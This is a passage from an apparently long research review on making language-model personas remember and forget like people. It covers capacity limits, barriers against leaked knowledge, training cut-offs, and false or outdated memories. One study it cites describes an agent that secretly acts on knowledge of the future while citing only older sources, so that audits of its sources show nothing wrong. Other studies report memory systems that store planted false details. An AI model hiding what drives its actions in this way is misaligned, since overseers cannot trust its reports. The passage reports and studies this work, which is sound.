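| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 0.626 | 0.638 | 0.743 |
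| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 20 | 7 | 0.606 | 0.649 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 20 | 4.34 | 9 | 0.620 | 0.753 | 0.819 |
| Qwen3-8B Thinking | 20 | 12.6 | 7 | 0.602 | 0.676 | 0.865 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.766 | 0.782 | 0.820 |

The Compactor improved the average for every model in the table more than the reminder did. Its largest gain on digit span was 0.61, for both Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-8B Thinking. It also did better than a free-form summary of about a paragraph on the two models tested with both methods, so the benefit doesn't come from summarizing alone.

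Claude Opus 4.6 still recalled all 20 digits, because the software enforces a limit of four entries but doesn't limit their length, and four entries of five digits are enough. The prompt's instruction to keep one to three items in each entry would allow at most 12 digits, but nothing enforces it, and Claude and GPT-5.4 evidently exceeded it. In the version that Leong and colleagues tested, an entry is one sentence of at most 15 words.

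Claude also gained nothing on variable mapping, crafting or factual questions. It answered all ten factual questions correctly from its four entries, whereas people got 7.08 right and Llama 3.3 70B only 4.92. Qwen3-30B Instruct's very large gain on N-back has little to do with forgetting. It scored 0% without the Compactor and 85% with it, and its humanlikeness on that test rose by 0.83. The Compactor may have corrected the format of its answers.

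### The same score from different mistakes

Llama 3 8B recalled no digits with the Compactor, yet its humanlikeness on digit span rose from 0.32 to 0.68, because 0 is closer to the human average of about 7 than its original span of 20 was. A model can also match the human average without reproducing the variation between people, as fifty copies of a person who recalls seven digits would. The Compactor's average digit spans are all whole numbers, as they would be if a model got the same result in every run. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the method to reproduce variation between people.

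The mistakes themselves differ as well. Models that received the reminder tended to give a list of the right length with one or two wrong digits in the middle. Their wrong answers had the correct length 87% of the time, compared with 55% for people. With the Compactor, models often gave the beginning of the list and stopped, for example answering 31034 when the list was 31034131. The researchers calculated how often a digit was wrong when the one before it was wrong too:

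| Who answered | Chance of an error after an error |
|---|---|
| People | 71.2% |
| Models with the reminder | 56.1% |
| Models with the Compactor | 94.1% |

A single wrong digit in an otherwise correct list lowers the share of errors that are followed by another error, because the next digit is right. A list that breaks off early raises that share, because every missing digit after the first follows another missing digit. People fall between the two because they tend to lose their place for a few digits and sometimes recover.

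The data from Norwegian pupils allow a similar comparison for ordinary reading. Balog and Bakken's simulator has the model extract four facts from a text, then answer questions from those facts without the text. They compared this with several simpler ways of lowering a model's score. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with a second group of real pupils as the standard. The third column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of simulated and real scores, which is zero when the two match. The last column shows how closely the difficulty of each question for simulated pupils matches its difficulty for real ones, with 1 as a perfect match.

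| Who answered | Gap from the real average, in points | Difference in spread of scores | Agreement on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other real pupils | 2.6 | 0.006 | 0.895 |
| Persona prompt only | 27.9 | 0.679 | 0.241 |
| Persona told to get 65–70% right | 27.7 | 0.661 | 0.220 |
| Correct answers changed to wrong ones at random | 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.216 |
| Four facts, chosen by the model | 3.7 | 0.093 | 0.301 |
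| Four facts, kept at random from twelve | 0.4 | 0.084 | 0.304 |
| Two facts, chosen with the question in view | 23.8 | 0.475 | 0.455 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 | 0.518 | 0.409 |

With four facts, the average and the spread come close to those of real pupils. But changing correct answers at random, which involves no forgetting, does nearly as well on the spread (0.102 compared with 0.093). Balog and Bakken write that this control fails to reproduce the spread, but their figures hardly support that. The control more clearly fails to reproduce which questions are hard.

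The four-fact pupil also does badly on that measure, worse than random guessing. Questions that require ticking every correct box are hard for pupils and nearly impossible for a guesser, while a guesser gets half of the true-or-false questions right. A question's format therefore predicts some of its difficulty without any reading. Choosing two facts after seeing the question gives the best agreement in the table apart from real pupils, but those simulated pupils get over 90% of the answers right, so neither design matches real pupils on both how many mistakes they make and which questions they miss.

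Leong and colleagues found the same pattern with adults. They had 201 people listen once to passages about a minute long, on subjects such as the Mirelon, an invented fruit whose flesh is yellow because of a pigment called nivellin. The listeners answered 46.7% of the questions exactly right. Restating each fact once raised accuracy by 10.6 points, and adding a paragraph about a similar fruit lowered it by 5.2. Some simulators with limited memory matched all of these figures. A version that kept four facts at random from a list of twelve matched them as well as any version that let the model choose which facts to keep.

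No simulator matched people on which questions were hard. Difficulty scores from two random halves of the listeners had a correlation of 0.94. Qwen3-4B, one of the closest models, reached 0.58 when it kept facts at random, and GPT-6 Sol scored −0.17 with the same method. Random selection can get the total right because that depends mainly on how many facts survive, but which questions people find hard depends on which facts survive, and a random draw contains no information about that.

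People and simulators also made different kinds of mistake. After hearing about the second fruit, people accepted more false statements about the first, 14.4% compared with 10.9%. The false options never came from the passage, so listeners were accepting things that sounded right, such as a pigment called thornellin, rather than attributing one fruit's features to the other. When all the statements were false, people answered correctly only about 35% of the time. The typical model seldom accepted a false statement, but missed more true ones after the paragraph about the second fruit was added. The listeners heard the passages while the models read transcripts, so mishearing unfamiliar names may explain some of the difference.

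A capacity limit therefore mostly leaves a persona without an answer. If Marcus's entry about Dana's interview doesn't survive, he will say that he doesn't know when it is. A real neighbour might say with some confidence that it is on Thursday.

### Predicting what a reader will remember

A simulator that doesn't make human mistakes could still be useful if it could predict which of two texts people will remember better. Wang and colleagues tested this with ten invented biographies, each written in four versions: plain, in harder language, with the key facts stated twice, and with irrelevant details added. One hundred people each read one of the 40 texts for three minutes and then answered ten questions from memory. For random pairs of texts, the researchers checked whether the simulator and the readers did better on the same one.

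Llama 3 8B with the Compactor did best, agreeing with the readers on 64.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. With only the task description and the text in its prompt, the same model agreed on 46.7%. Other models improved less or not at all. Since this was the best of nine models, some of its lead may be luck.

The human data are also weak. With 100 readers and 40 texts, each text averaged two or three readers, so one inattentive person could change its rank. Even a perfect simulator would disagree with the observed ranking on some pairs. The result suggests that a memory limit can make a simulator more useful to a teacher, but measuring how much would require a test with many more readers per text.

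In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) built a simulated reader of science news and added its parts one at a time. Thirty students had answered questions before and after reading, and they could be right, wrong or unsure. The simulated readers could be unsure only in later versions of the simulator. In the last version, the model states a probability for each option, and the software draws an answer from those probabilities.

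| Simulated reader | Average error in the share of correct answers | Divergence from the students' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0.611 | 4.953 |
| Adds a mixture of personas | 0.601 | 4.897 |
| Adds answering from a short memory | 0.526 | 4.613 |
| Adds an "I do not know" option | 0.395 | 0.381 |
| Adds stated probabilities | 0.329 | 0.023 |

The "I do not know" option accounts for nearly all of the reduction in Kullback–Leibler divergence (the last column), and the memory limit for little of it. But as with LifeMem, much of the divergence is a penalty for missing answers, and the earlier versions couldn't answer "I do not know" at all. The memory limit made more difference to the error in correct answers, which it reduced by 0.075, compared with 0.131 for the "I do not know" option and 0.066 for stated probabilities. Both columns show that a reader with a short memory also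 needs a way to be unsure, or it will guess confidently when a memory is missing.

The final match (0.023) is less impressive than it looks, because Soós and colleagues adjusted the simulator to fit answers from the same study. Its predictions of how much people would learn correlated at only 0.26 with how much they did learn. They use the simulator to filter draft articles before testing them on people, and advise against using it to replace those tests.

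### Limits inside the model

Another approach changes the model instead of its prompt. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) used machine unlearning, a form of further training that suppresses chosen knowledge. The simulated students gave more novice-like answers than students created by prompting alone, and they recovered part of the lost knowledge when someone taught them. This method suits a simulated pupil who shouldn't yet know algebra, but it wouldn't make Marcus forget Tuesday's conversation, because that conversation was never in the model's weights.

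Training a model on human behaviour doesn't necessarily give it human memory either. Centaur, a language model trained on data from psychology experiments, predicts participants' choices well. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that its context window has no limit comparable to the three or four items people retain, and that it shows neither decay nor interference between memories. Centaur still reproduces the mix of strategies people use in a well-known decision task, so a close match to human choices is weak evidence of humanlike memory.

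A cheaper option is to use a smaller model. In the study by Leong and colleagues, models with 2 to 7 billion parameters agreed with people about difficult questions better than the largest models did, and Balog and Bakken also got their most realistic pupils from less capable models. However, in the study of practice lessons, more capable models generally kept better to their assigned profiles, and *The Imperfect Learner* (2025) likewise found that stronger models can hold back prior knowledge while some others struggle to. These results are compatible if capable models are better both at following a profile and at fitting information into a few notes. A small model may also misunderstand the passage, and the resulting mistakes would look like forgetting in the scores.

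*Beyond Prompt* (2026) tries to reproduce false memories, which a capacity limit does not produce. It simulates patients with cognitive impairment by steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it generates text. Its instructions for producing examples call for several kinds of memory failure, including remembering nothing, guessing vaguely, recalling a fragment, and confidently stating something false.

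Software could introduce such errors into an ordinary persona's notes, for instance by changing Dana's interview from Friday to Thursday, but it is difficult to decide which details to change and how often. The experiments offer little guidance for a persona simulated over weeks, because people answered within minutes of reading or listening. Without records of what real neighbours get wrong after a week, altering notes at random would have the same weakness as dropping them at random, since the persona might make the right number of mistakes but about the wrong details.

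## How is a persona kept from knowing what it never witnessed?

A persona that has forgotten an event and one that never learned of it can both answer "I don't know", but only the first should be able to recall it when reminded. Suppose Marcus heard on Tuesday about Dana's job interview at the hospital and has forgotten it by Saturday. If someone mentions the hospital, he may remember the interview. Priya, another neighbour, was away on Tuesday and nobody has told her, so she has no memory of it to recover. Decay and capacity limits are suitable for modelling Marcus's forgetting because they make a memory harder to reach, but Priya's software should give her no access to the event at all.

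Priya's answers can include facts she shouldn't know, either because the software put someone else's record in her prompt or because the model learned them in training.

### Barriers in the software

The most basic safeguard is to give each persona its own memory store. If the personas share one database, a search for "Dana" and "hospital" returns the best-matching record regardless of which persona heard the news. Adding an owner field to each record works equally well if every search checks it.

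Separate stores help only if each one records just the events its persona perceived, so the software also has to filter perception, as Smallville does with its visual range. Park and colleagues also gave each resident a private map of the town. It starts with the resident's home, workplace and usual shops, and grows as the resident explores. The map shows each place as the resident last saw it. If Isabella leaves the café with the coffee machine off and someone then switches it on, her map shows it as off until she returns.

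Time stamps matter when a store contains events from after the moment the persona is supposed to be living in. This happens when a researcher loads a whole novel into a store, or runs a simulation to Saturday and then questions Marcus as he was on Wednesday. The search then has to exclude later records before ranking the rest. It should date each record by when the persona learned of the event, which may be well after it happened. It must also exclude reflections and summaries written after the cut-off, even if they describe earlier events.

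Personas also shouldn't share a transcript of the whole simulation. In Smallville, the simulated town Park and colleagues describe, each speaker draws only on their own memories and the conversation so far. A prompt containing a log of the whole town would reveal events the persona never witnessed, whatever other safeguards were in place.

*Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests several of these barriers together on characters from eight novels. Its system, ReverieMem, gives each character a private store of scenes and labels every general fact with the characters who could know it. A character could know a fact if they took part in the event, observed it, or belong to an organization where the fact is public, or if everyone in the story's world knows it. Inspector Lestrade, for example, shouldn't confirm a deduction that Sherlock Holmes made when Lestrade wasn't there.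 Searches also exclude anything after the point in the story where the question is set.

GPT-5-mini played the characters and answered 4,386 multiple-choice questions, each with an option to say that the character couldn't know.

| What the character could draw on | Correct answers when it could know | Correct refusals when it couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 36.4% | 38.2% |
| Ordinary search of a shared store | 63.8% | 10.0% |
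| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% |
| ReverieMem without the rule on who may know what | 55.0% | 49.8% |
| ReverieMem with that rule's labels randomized | 30.5% | 77.2% |

The shared store improved recall but nearly eliminated refusals, because it gave characters answers they should not have had. Random labels kept refusals high only by hiding much of what the characters should have known. The full system's result is somewhat circular, because the same labels control what a character can retrieve and determine which questions it should refuse. The test therefore shows that the barrier works when the labels are right, and the same team checked the labels.

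### One writer or several?

In many early simulations, a single model wrote both sides of a conversation. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su et al., 2024) compared this method with separate agents that had private goals and secrets, and with separate agents that could read each other's private information. GPT-4 scored the characters from 0 to 10 on how well they achieved their goals.

| Arrangement | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
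|---|---|---|
| Separate agents, private information | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Separate agents, information shared | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| One writer | 8.44 | 8.40 |

The single writer succeeded partly because its characters used information they had no way of knowing. In one scenario, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a mutual friend. The single writer first mentioned the friend's name 13% of the way through the dialogue on average, compared with 39% for separate agents. When the characters bargained over a purchase, the single writer reached a deal 94% of the time, compared with 30% for separate agents.

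Separate agents also tended to be long-winded, and human raters found their dialogue less natural. Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on dialogues by a single writer. As a separate agent, the trained model sounded more natural and made deals 93% of the time, but it barely improved at finding mutual friends. The dialogues had taught it to name the right friend early, which works only for a writer who can see both lists.

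Readers often can't tell which arrangement a simulation used. According to Zhou and colleagues, Smallville's initial code wrote conversations much as a single writer would, although the Smallville paper describes each speaker's lines as coming from that speaker's own memories. A later version works differently. Zhou and colleagues propose publishing a "simulation card" with each study, stating what information the agents share.

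Those experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. More recent work suggests that the number of writers matters less than the information each one is given. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The model receives the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character knows. A companion then asks what the mechanics said.

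Zhang gave each of 480 scenes a twin with a different object and place, which makes it possible to subtract lucky guesses:

net use = share of replies naming the scene's own fact − share naming the twin's fact

In eleven models with publicly downloadable weights, net use of speech the character couldn't understand was 67 percentage points, and net use of speech it couldn't hear was 72. Yet most of the models answered correctly when asked separately what the character could perceive.

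Most of the proprietary models leaked far less. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never exceeded 1 point in the main tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed below 6. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 36 points in one condition. In another, a higher reasoning setting cut its leak from 26 points to 3. But changing the prompt format raised the leak from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Sonnet. For Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, changing only the layout of the scene data raised net use from 0 to 62. A model that doesn't leak in one simulation may therefore leak in another that arranges the same information differently.

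The open-weight models leaked only about 6 points less when they wrote the character's line as the scene's author than when they played the character. Splitting a single writer into several agents would therefore do little to prevent leaks if each agent still read the full scene.

Zhang also compared remedies. A rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered the leak by about 20 points, but the characters' use of what they were allowed to know also fell by 9 points. Having the model first list what the character could perceive cut the leak by 65% on average, although six models often listed speech the character hadn't heard.

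Filtering the input worked best. The software replaced each hidden event with its visible part, such as "Alex appears to put something away", which reduced the average leak from 61 points to zero with no loss of permitted knowledge. Deleting the event also stopped the leak, but characters mentioned the visible part in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% when the event was replaced. So if Priya is across the street and sees Marcus and Dana talking, her store should record that they talked. The scenes were short, with one hidden fact each, and the method depends on the software having a correct record of who perceived what.

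### Knowledge that comes from training

A filter on the prompt can't stop a character from using what the model learned in training. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 14 characters from four series of novels, including Harry Potter. Each of its 10,895 questions places a character at a particular moment. For instance, a first-year Harry who is asked about his wife shouldn't name the woman he marries as an adult. Other questions cover past events, including some the character didn't attend.

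The table shows how often models avoided revealing the future on a sample of 200 questions. In every row, the prompt included an instruction not to mention later events.

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 46.0% | 46.5% | 29.0% | 44.5% |
| With a search limited to earlier events | 51.0% | 50.0% | 37.5% | 48.0% |
| With a check before answering | 94.5% | 92.5% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

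Limiting the search by date helped little, because the model already knew the later passages that the limit excluded. Searching without the limit made the results worse, lowering GPT-4 Turbo's score to 33.5%.

The check uses a separate call to the model to identify the book and chapter that the question concerns. If they come after the character's point in the story, the software adds a warning to the prompt that the question is about the future. The check relies on the same knowledge it is meant to keep out of the answer, because the model must recognize an event to date it. This may be why weaker models benefited less. Mistaken warnings also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about past events that the character had attended, from 90% to 83%.

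Later benchmarks separate skills that TimeChara combined. *CHARM* (2026) first asks whether a historical character has heard of a modern concept, then asks a factual question about the concept without mentioning the time gap. According to Zhang, the models could recognize what a role wouldn't know but still answered as if the role knew it. *ArcANE* (2026) tests how a character behaves at different points in a story, since a character can avoid spoilers and still act like the person they will later become. *Concept Incongruence* (2025) has models play 100 historical figures and asks them about US presidents, including some who held office after the figure's death.

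Given only a profile, GPT-5-mini had a 38% rate of correct refusals, which shows that a newer model can still overstep a character's knowledge. However, it was right on only 36% of the questions the character could answer, so many of its failures to refuse may have been guesses. In Zhang's tests, the prompt stated what the character couldn't perceive, but nothing in a prompt marks the facts a model learned in training, so the proprietary models' good results there may not carry over to training knowledge.

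Researchers have also written stricter instructions. A prompt in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tells the model that its memory ends on a given date and that it must assume it "never learned" anything later, however familiar it seems. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) starts from a similar prompt and proposes that the model recall information before answering. Both approaches leave the later facts in the model's weights.

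Later knowledge can also affect what a persona does without appearing in anything it says. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that knows how a company will fare and investigates that company first, but cites only documents from before the cut-off, so checking the dates of its sources would reveal nothing wrong. The study instead measures what a model can recall about two companies' future revenue, then tests whether that knowledge predicts what the agent looks up.

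### Models that stop at a date

The most direct remedy is to train a model only on text from before the chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve such models, with yearly cut-offs from 2013 to 2024. Each model's performance at predicting text from different periods changes clearly at its cut-off. When asked about Claude Code, a product released in 2025, the 2024 model didn't recognize it but invented an answer instead of saying it didn't know. A persona run on such a model still needs instructions on what to do when it doesn't know something.

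These models have 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that usually play personas, and would probably play them less well. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) names computing power and the limited supply of historical text as the main obstacles to better models. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) offers versions that can hold a conversation, as a persona must.

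Dates on documents can also be wrong. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". A researcher should therefore test a model for knowledge from after its training data's stated cut-off.

### A voter in 2015

Suppose a researcher creates Ruth, a fictional American voter, and interviews her as if it were 1 October 2015. Her memory store draws on a survey respondent's answers from 2012 to 2020, and she lives in a simulated town with other voters.

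| Possible leak | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Ruth knows that her neighbour secretly plans to switch parties | A separate store for each persona |
| She quotes a meeting that she didn't attend | A filter on what she perceives |
| She recalls the respondent's account of voting in 2016 | A time stamp on each record |
| She repeats another voter's interview | No shared transcript |
| She names the winner of the 2016 election from training | A check before the answer, in many cases; a model with an earlier cut-off |
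| She follows the eventual winner's campaign unusually closely | A model with an earlier cut-off |
| The interviewer asks how she felt when Donald Trump won | None of these, because the question itself reveals the result |

If the researcher asks who won the 2016 election, a check can date it to November of that year and warn the model that the vote is in Ruth's future. But if the researcher asks who Ruth thinks will win next year, the same check might label the whole subject as future and make her refuse, when she should be able to name a favourite. The researcher should therefore also ask about things she ought to know, such as who is running.

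A dated model makes that guess more trustworthy, but its cutoff has to fit the interview date. DatedGPT's 2024 model contains only text from before 2024. If the 2015 model follows the same rule, it lacks news from the first nine months of Ruth's year, including most of the candidates' announcements. The researcher would have to add that news, with dates, to Ruth's store. The 2016 model would have the news, but it would also include text from the three months after the interview.

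## How do a persona's memories go wrong over time?

A persona can form false memories even if its memory store is private and it perceives only what it should, because each new record depends on what the model wrote and did before. The model may invent details that the software then stores as facts. A wrong conclusion may shape later events that seem to support it, and a record may stay in the store after it stops being true. A persona's behavior can also shift as its store grows, even if the records are accurate.

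### Invented details

Smallville's characters seldom made up whole events. They sometimes failed to recall something and admitted it. When they did invent something, it was usually a detail added to something true, such as Isabella's claim that Sam would make an announcement the next day.

Such a detail does more damage once the software stores it. Suppose Isabella mentions the announcement to Tom. An accurate record for Tom would read "Isabella said that Sam will make an announcement tomorrow". If the software shortens this to "Sam will make an announcement tomorrow", the record becomes false, and nobody can trace it back to the model's guess from the record alone.

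In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured where errors enter assistants' memory systems. They invented 20 users whose jobs, health, relationships and tastes change over the years, and had models write the users' conversations with an assistant. They marked about 15,000 memories that a system should save or update, and wrote 3,467 questions. They also planted false details that the assistant mentions and the user doesn't confirm. For example, the assistant may say that a friend named Mark supported the user, when the friend was Joseph.

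The table shows results for histories of about 160,000 tokens per user. Some results for Zep are missing because it offers no way to list what it saved from a given conversation.

| System | Memories captured | Accuracy of saved records | Traps avoided | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Correct answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 45% | 62% | 37% | 67% | 15% |
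| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 57% | 26% | 74% | 53% | 19% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 52% | 16% | 82% | 54% | 22% |
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 81% | 5% | 94% | 35% | 30% |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47% | 52% | 55% | 22% |

MemOS captured the most real memories, but it also saved more than half of the false details planted as traps. It saved about 72,000 records, nearly five for every memory the researchers had marked. When they added irrelevant conversations until each history reached a million tokens, MemOS avoided only 29% of the traps. Mem0 avoided 88%, but mainly because it saved very little, including just 3% of the real memories.

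When systems failed to update a memory correctly, they usually left the old version in place. They rarely replaced it with something false. Wrong updates made up at most 1.2% of those due, partly because the systems attempted so few. Of the updates they did make, between 1% (MemOS) and 10% (Memobase) were wrong. Invented details were therefore more common when a system first wrote a memory and when the model answered, although some false answers repeated earlier errors.

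Several of the researchers also worked on MemOS, which scored highest, and GPT-4o judged the results. The comparison between systems is therefore less reliable than the finding that all of them saved many inaccurate records.

Any remark someone else makes about a persona's past can become a false memory. If a neighbour tells Marcus, "You promised to help me move", the software should record the exact words and that the neighbour said them. It should also store Marcus's replies as things he said. This would not stop him from embellishing an answer, but it would keep the embellishment from being stored as fact. Recording the source of each statement also helps to trace false memories that someone plants deliberately, for instance through a document or a leading conversation.

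### A false conclusion that creates its own evidence

Reflections can also cause what Du calls self-reinforcing error. In his example, an agent wrongly concludes that a piece of software always fails with a certain setting. The agent then avoids that setting, so it never finds out it was wrong.

A social conclusion can also produce new evidence in its favour. Suppose Marcus greets Dana on Tuesday, but Dana is wearing earphones and doesn't hear him.

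| Day | Conclusion in Marcus's prompt | What Marcus does | New record | New conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | None | Greets Dana | Dana walked past without answering | Dana is annoyed with him |
| Wednesday | Dana is annoyed with him | Nods and keeps walking | Dana nodded and didn't stop | Dana is avoiding him |
| Thursday | Dana is avoiding him | Asks someone else to take in a parcel, as Dana usually does | Dana asked curtly why he hadn't asked her | Dana dislikes him |

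By Thursday, three true records support Marcus's conclusion, but his own coldness led to two of them, so those two are not independent evidence. If the software running Dana also writes reflections, she may by now have concluded that Marcus is unfriendly. His belief that something is wrong between them would then be true, although it was false when he formed it.

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, studied false conclusions in agents that use Reflexion. In this method, an agent that fails a task writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before the next attempt. They examined logs from GPT-3.5 Turbo attempting household tasks in a text-based simulation, and measured how often it repeated itself:

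repetition rate = later notes that nearly copy an earlier one / all notes after the first

In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed at least one note, the rate was 0.5 or higher. None of the 121 notes from those tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. It wrote 14 notes about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulation gave it the correct task at the start of every attempt.

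Even when its notes repeat an error, an agent may have failed simply because the task was hard. To check, the researchers reran the 16 tasks, erasing the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent solved two on the first try, compared with seven and eight attempts in the original logs. It didn't solve the other 14 within ten attempts.

Those 14 are hard to interpret because the results table and the text disagree. The table lists them as taking between 2 and 14 attempts in the original logs, which would mean the agent did better with its false notes than with none. But the text counts all 16 as unsolved within ten attempts under the original method, which also conflicts with the seven and eight attempts. The experiment gives clear evidence of repeated false notes, but only two examples in which they seem to have done harm.

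The problem also depends on the model. The later GPT-4o mini named the right object in every note but solved only two of the tasks. It also still repeated itself, at an average rate of 0.53, compared with 0.64 for the older model.

The type of feedback may also matter. Repetitive notes appeared in 17% of programming tasks, where a failed test shows which input went wrong, and in 82% of online shopping tasks, where the agent learned only that it had failed. These tasks differ in other ways too, but social life often resembles the shopping tasks, as when Marcus can't tell from Dana's silence what caused it.

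### Does citing evidence help?

Du's remedy, reflection grounding, requires the model to cite particular events for each conclusion, as Smallville's reflections already do. This would block a claim that Dana insulted Marcus, because no record mentions an insult, but it would allow the claim that she is annoyed with him, because the record of her walking past is real. Du acknowledges that real events can still be unrepresentative.

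Dixit and colleagues tested a version of this remedy in which the model had to quote the failed step and the simulation's response, then state the cause and a new plan. It solved two of the 16 tasks, the same number as with no memory.

In another test, an ordinary program found the failed and repeated actions and inserted them into the prompt that asks for a note. The agent then solved three tasks. The share of notes naming the correct object rose from 0% to 86%, and the repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. However, the new prompt also stated the task, so the agent could have copied the object's name from there. A town simulation could similarly use a program to record that Dana was wearing earphones, if Marcus was close enough to see them.

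True records can also lead a model to a bad rule. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent that solved arithmetic problems and had learned from its memories to associate the word "Tuesday" with doubling. It worked out on its own that the correct answer to a new problem was 61, but it still doubled it and answered 122. The agent had treated a coincidence as a rule, and a list of supporting records would not have revealed the mistake, because the records did contain the pattern.

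Asking the same model to check its own conclusion may not help either. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model that both writes and evaluates an answer can rationalize its early errors. A more independent check would give the original observations, without the conclusion, to a separate model call and ask for several explanations. One explanation for Tuesday's encounter might be that Dana didn't hear. The software could also mark which events happened after Marcus formed his belief, so that a reader can discount evidence he may have caused.

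A designer may want to keep some false beliefs, because real neighbours misread one another too. But Marcus's misunderstandings should come from what he saw and the kind of person he is, not from a model's faulty inference. The checks above would help a researcher tell the two apart.

### Facts that have expired

A persona can also act on a fact that was true when the software stored it but is now out of date. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that received an email asking it to confirm an address with a corrected postal code, and replied with the old code from its memory. In another case, a student asked for a letter like those for others graduating in May 2024, but the assistant confirmed that she would graduate in December 2023, a date from an earlier plan.

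*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark that tests for such errors. Software simulated ten users with different professions over a week, a month and a quarter. The quarterly histories average 1,991 conversations per user, with 1,171 changes to what an assistant should remember. About 37% of those changes revise or remove something. To answer the benchmark's 600 questions, a system must recall information, draw conclusions from it, or make recommendations.

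Each question comes with a list of current facts that the answer must contain and, where relevant, obsolete ones that it must leave out. The score is

score = max(0, P − λ · (1 − A))

where P is the share of required facts present, A is the share of obsolete facts absent, and λ is the number of obsolete facts divided by the total number of facts on both lists. Suppose someone asks where Dana works, after she has moved from the bakery to the hospital. Each list has one fact, so λ is 0.5. "At the hospital" scores 1, "at the bakery" scores 0, and an answer that gives both as current scores 0.5.

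The penalty for including an outdated fact is smaller when an answer needs many facts. If five facts are current and one is outdated, an answer with all six scores 0.83, while an answer with only four of the current facts scores 0.80. The formula therefore penalizes an outdated fact slightly less than an omission, even though telling someone to meet Dana at the wrong workplace may be worse than not mentioning where she works.

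The table shows average scores out of 100. GPT-5.2 received as much of the conversation history as would fit in its context window, while the other three systems searched a memory store.

| System | Recall, week | Recall, quarter | Recommendations, week | Recommendations, quarter | Reasoning, week | Reasoning, quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.3 | 23.4 | 54.8 | 53.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
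| A-Mem | 71.8 | 40.8 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| LangMem | 71.2 | 39.1 | 48.9 | 33.9 | 30.0 | 11.0 |
| Memobase | 43.6 | 15.2 | 68.9 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 1.0 |

The systems with a memory store used GPT-4o mini, a much older model than GPT-5.2, so the table doesn't isolate the value of a store. Each system's decline over time is easier to interpret. Across the six memory systems, the penalty for obsolete facts cancelled about an eighth of the points earned for current ones in the weekly histories, and more than a quarter in the quarterly ones. The penalty shrank for the models that read the history directly, because longer histories pushed both old and current facts out of the context window.

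Uddin and colleagues also examined 75 wrong answers, 25 from the best memory system for each type of task. Outdated memories caused 16 of the 25 bad recommendations. For example, one user had switched from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system suggested a historical biography. Incomplete retrieval caused 18 of the 25 recall errors and all 25 reasoning errors. Deleting old facts more aggressively would therefore fix many recommendations but do little for the other tasks.

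Du lists several remedies for outdated facts. A system can prefer the newest record, give more weight to what a user stated than to what the agent inferred, flag contradictions, and regularly retire expired entries. Decay is less precise, because a record's age alone doesn't show whether the fact is still true.

Some records go out of date without being contradicted. If Dana says in April that she is going to Lisbon in May, that statement is out of date by June. OpenAI's June 2026 change to ChatGPT's memory addresses this by rewriting a planned trip as a past one, which assumes that the trip happened. If Dana cancelled and told no one, "Dana went to Lisbon in May" would be an invented memory. "Dana planned to go to Lisbon in May" would be safer, and keeping the April wording as well would show what she said.

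A score like Memora's can be misleading for a persona. It would penalize Marcus for believing that Dana still works at the bakery even if he hasn't heard that she left. An obsolete fact counts as an error in his memory only if he has heard about the change.

### Conduct that shifts as the store fills

In Smallville, other characters suggested ideas for Isabella's party that didn't match her interests, including a Shakespeare reading and a networking event, but she rarely refused. Over the course of these conversations, her interests shifted towards theirs, and when someone asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. The researchers suspected that the model's training had made the characters too cooperative.

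It is hard to show that memory causes such a shift, because the persona's circumstances also change. Al-Tawaha and colleagues met this problem with emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. As an assistant with memory worked through one employee's mailbox, its unsafe replies accumulated, but so did those of an assistant without memory. The emails had become more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

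The researchers therefore kept the questions fixed and varied only the memory. They loaded the first 200 interactions into an assistant's store, froze the store, and put 40 test emails to the assistant without saving its replies. They repeated this with the first 400 interactions, the first 600, and so on. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if

- a judging model found the reply unsafe;
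- the same assistant gave a safe reply to the same email without memory;
- the unsafe content matched something that the assistant had retrieved.

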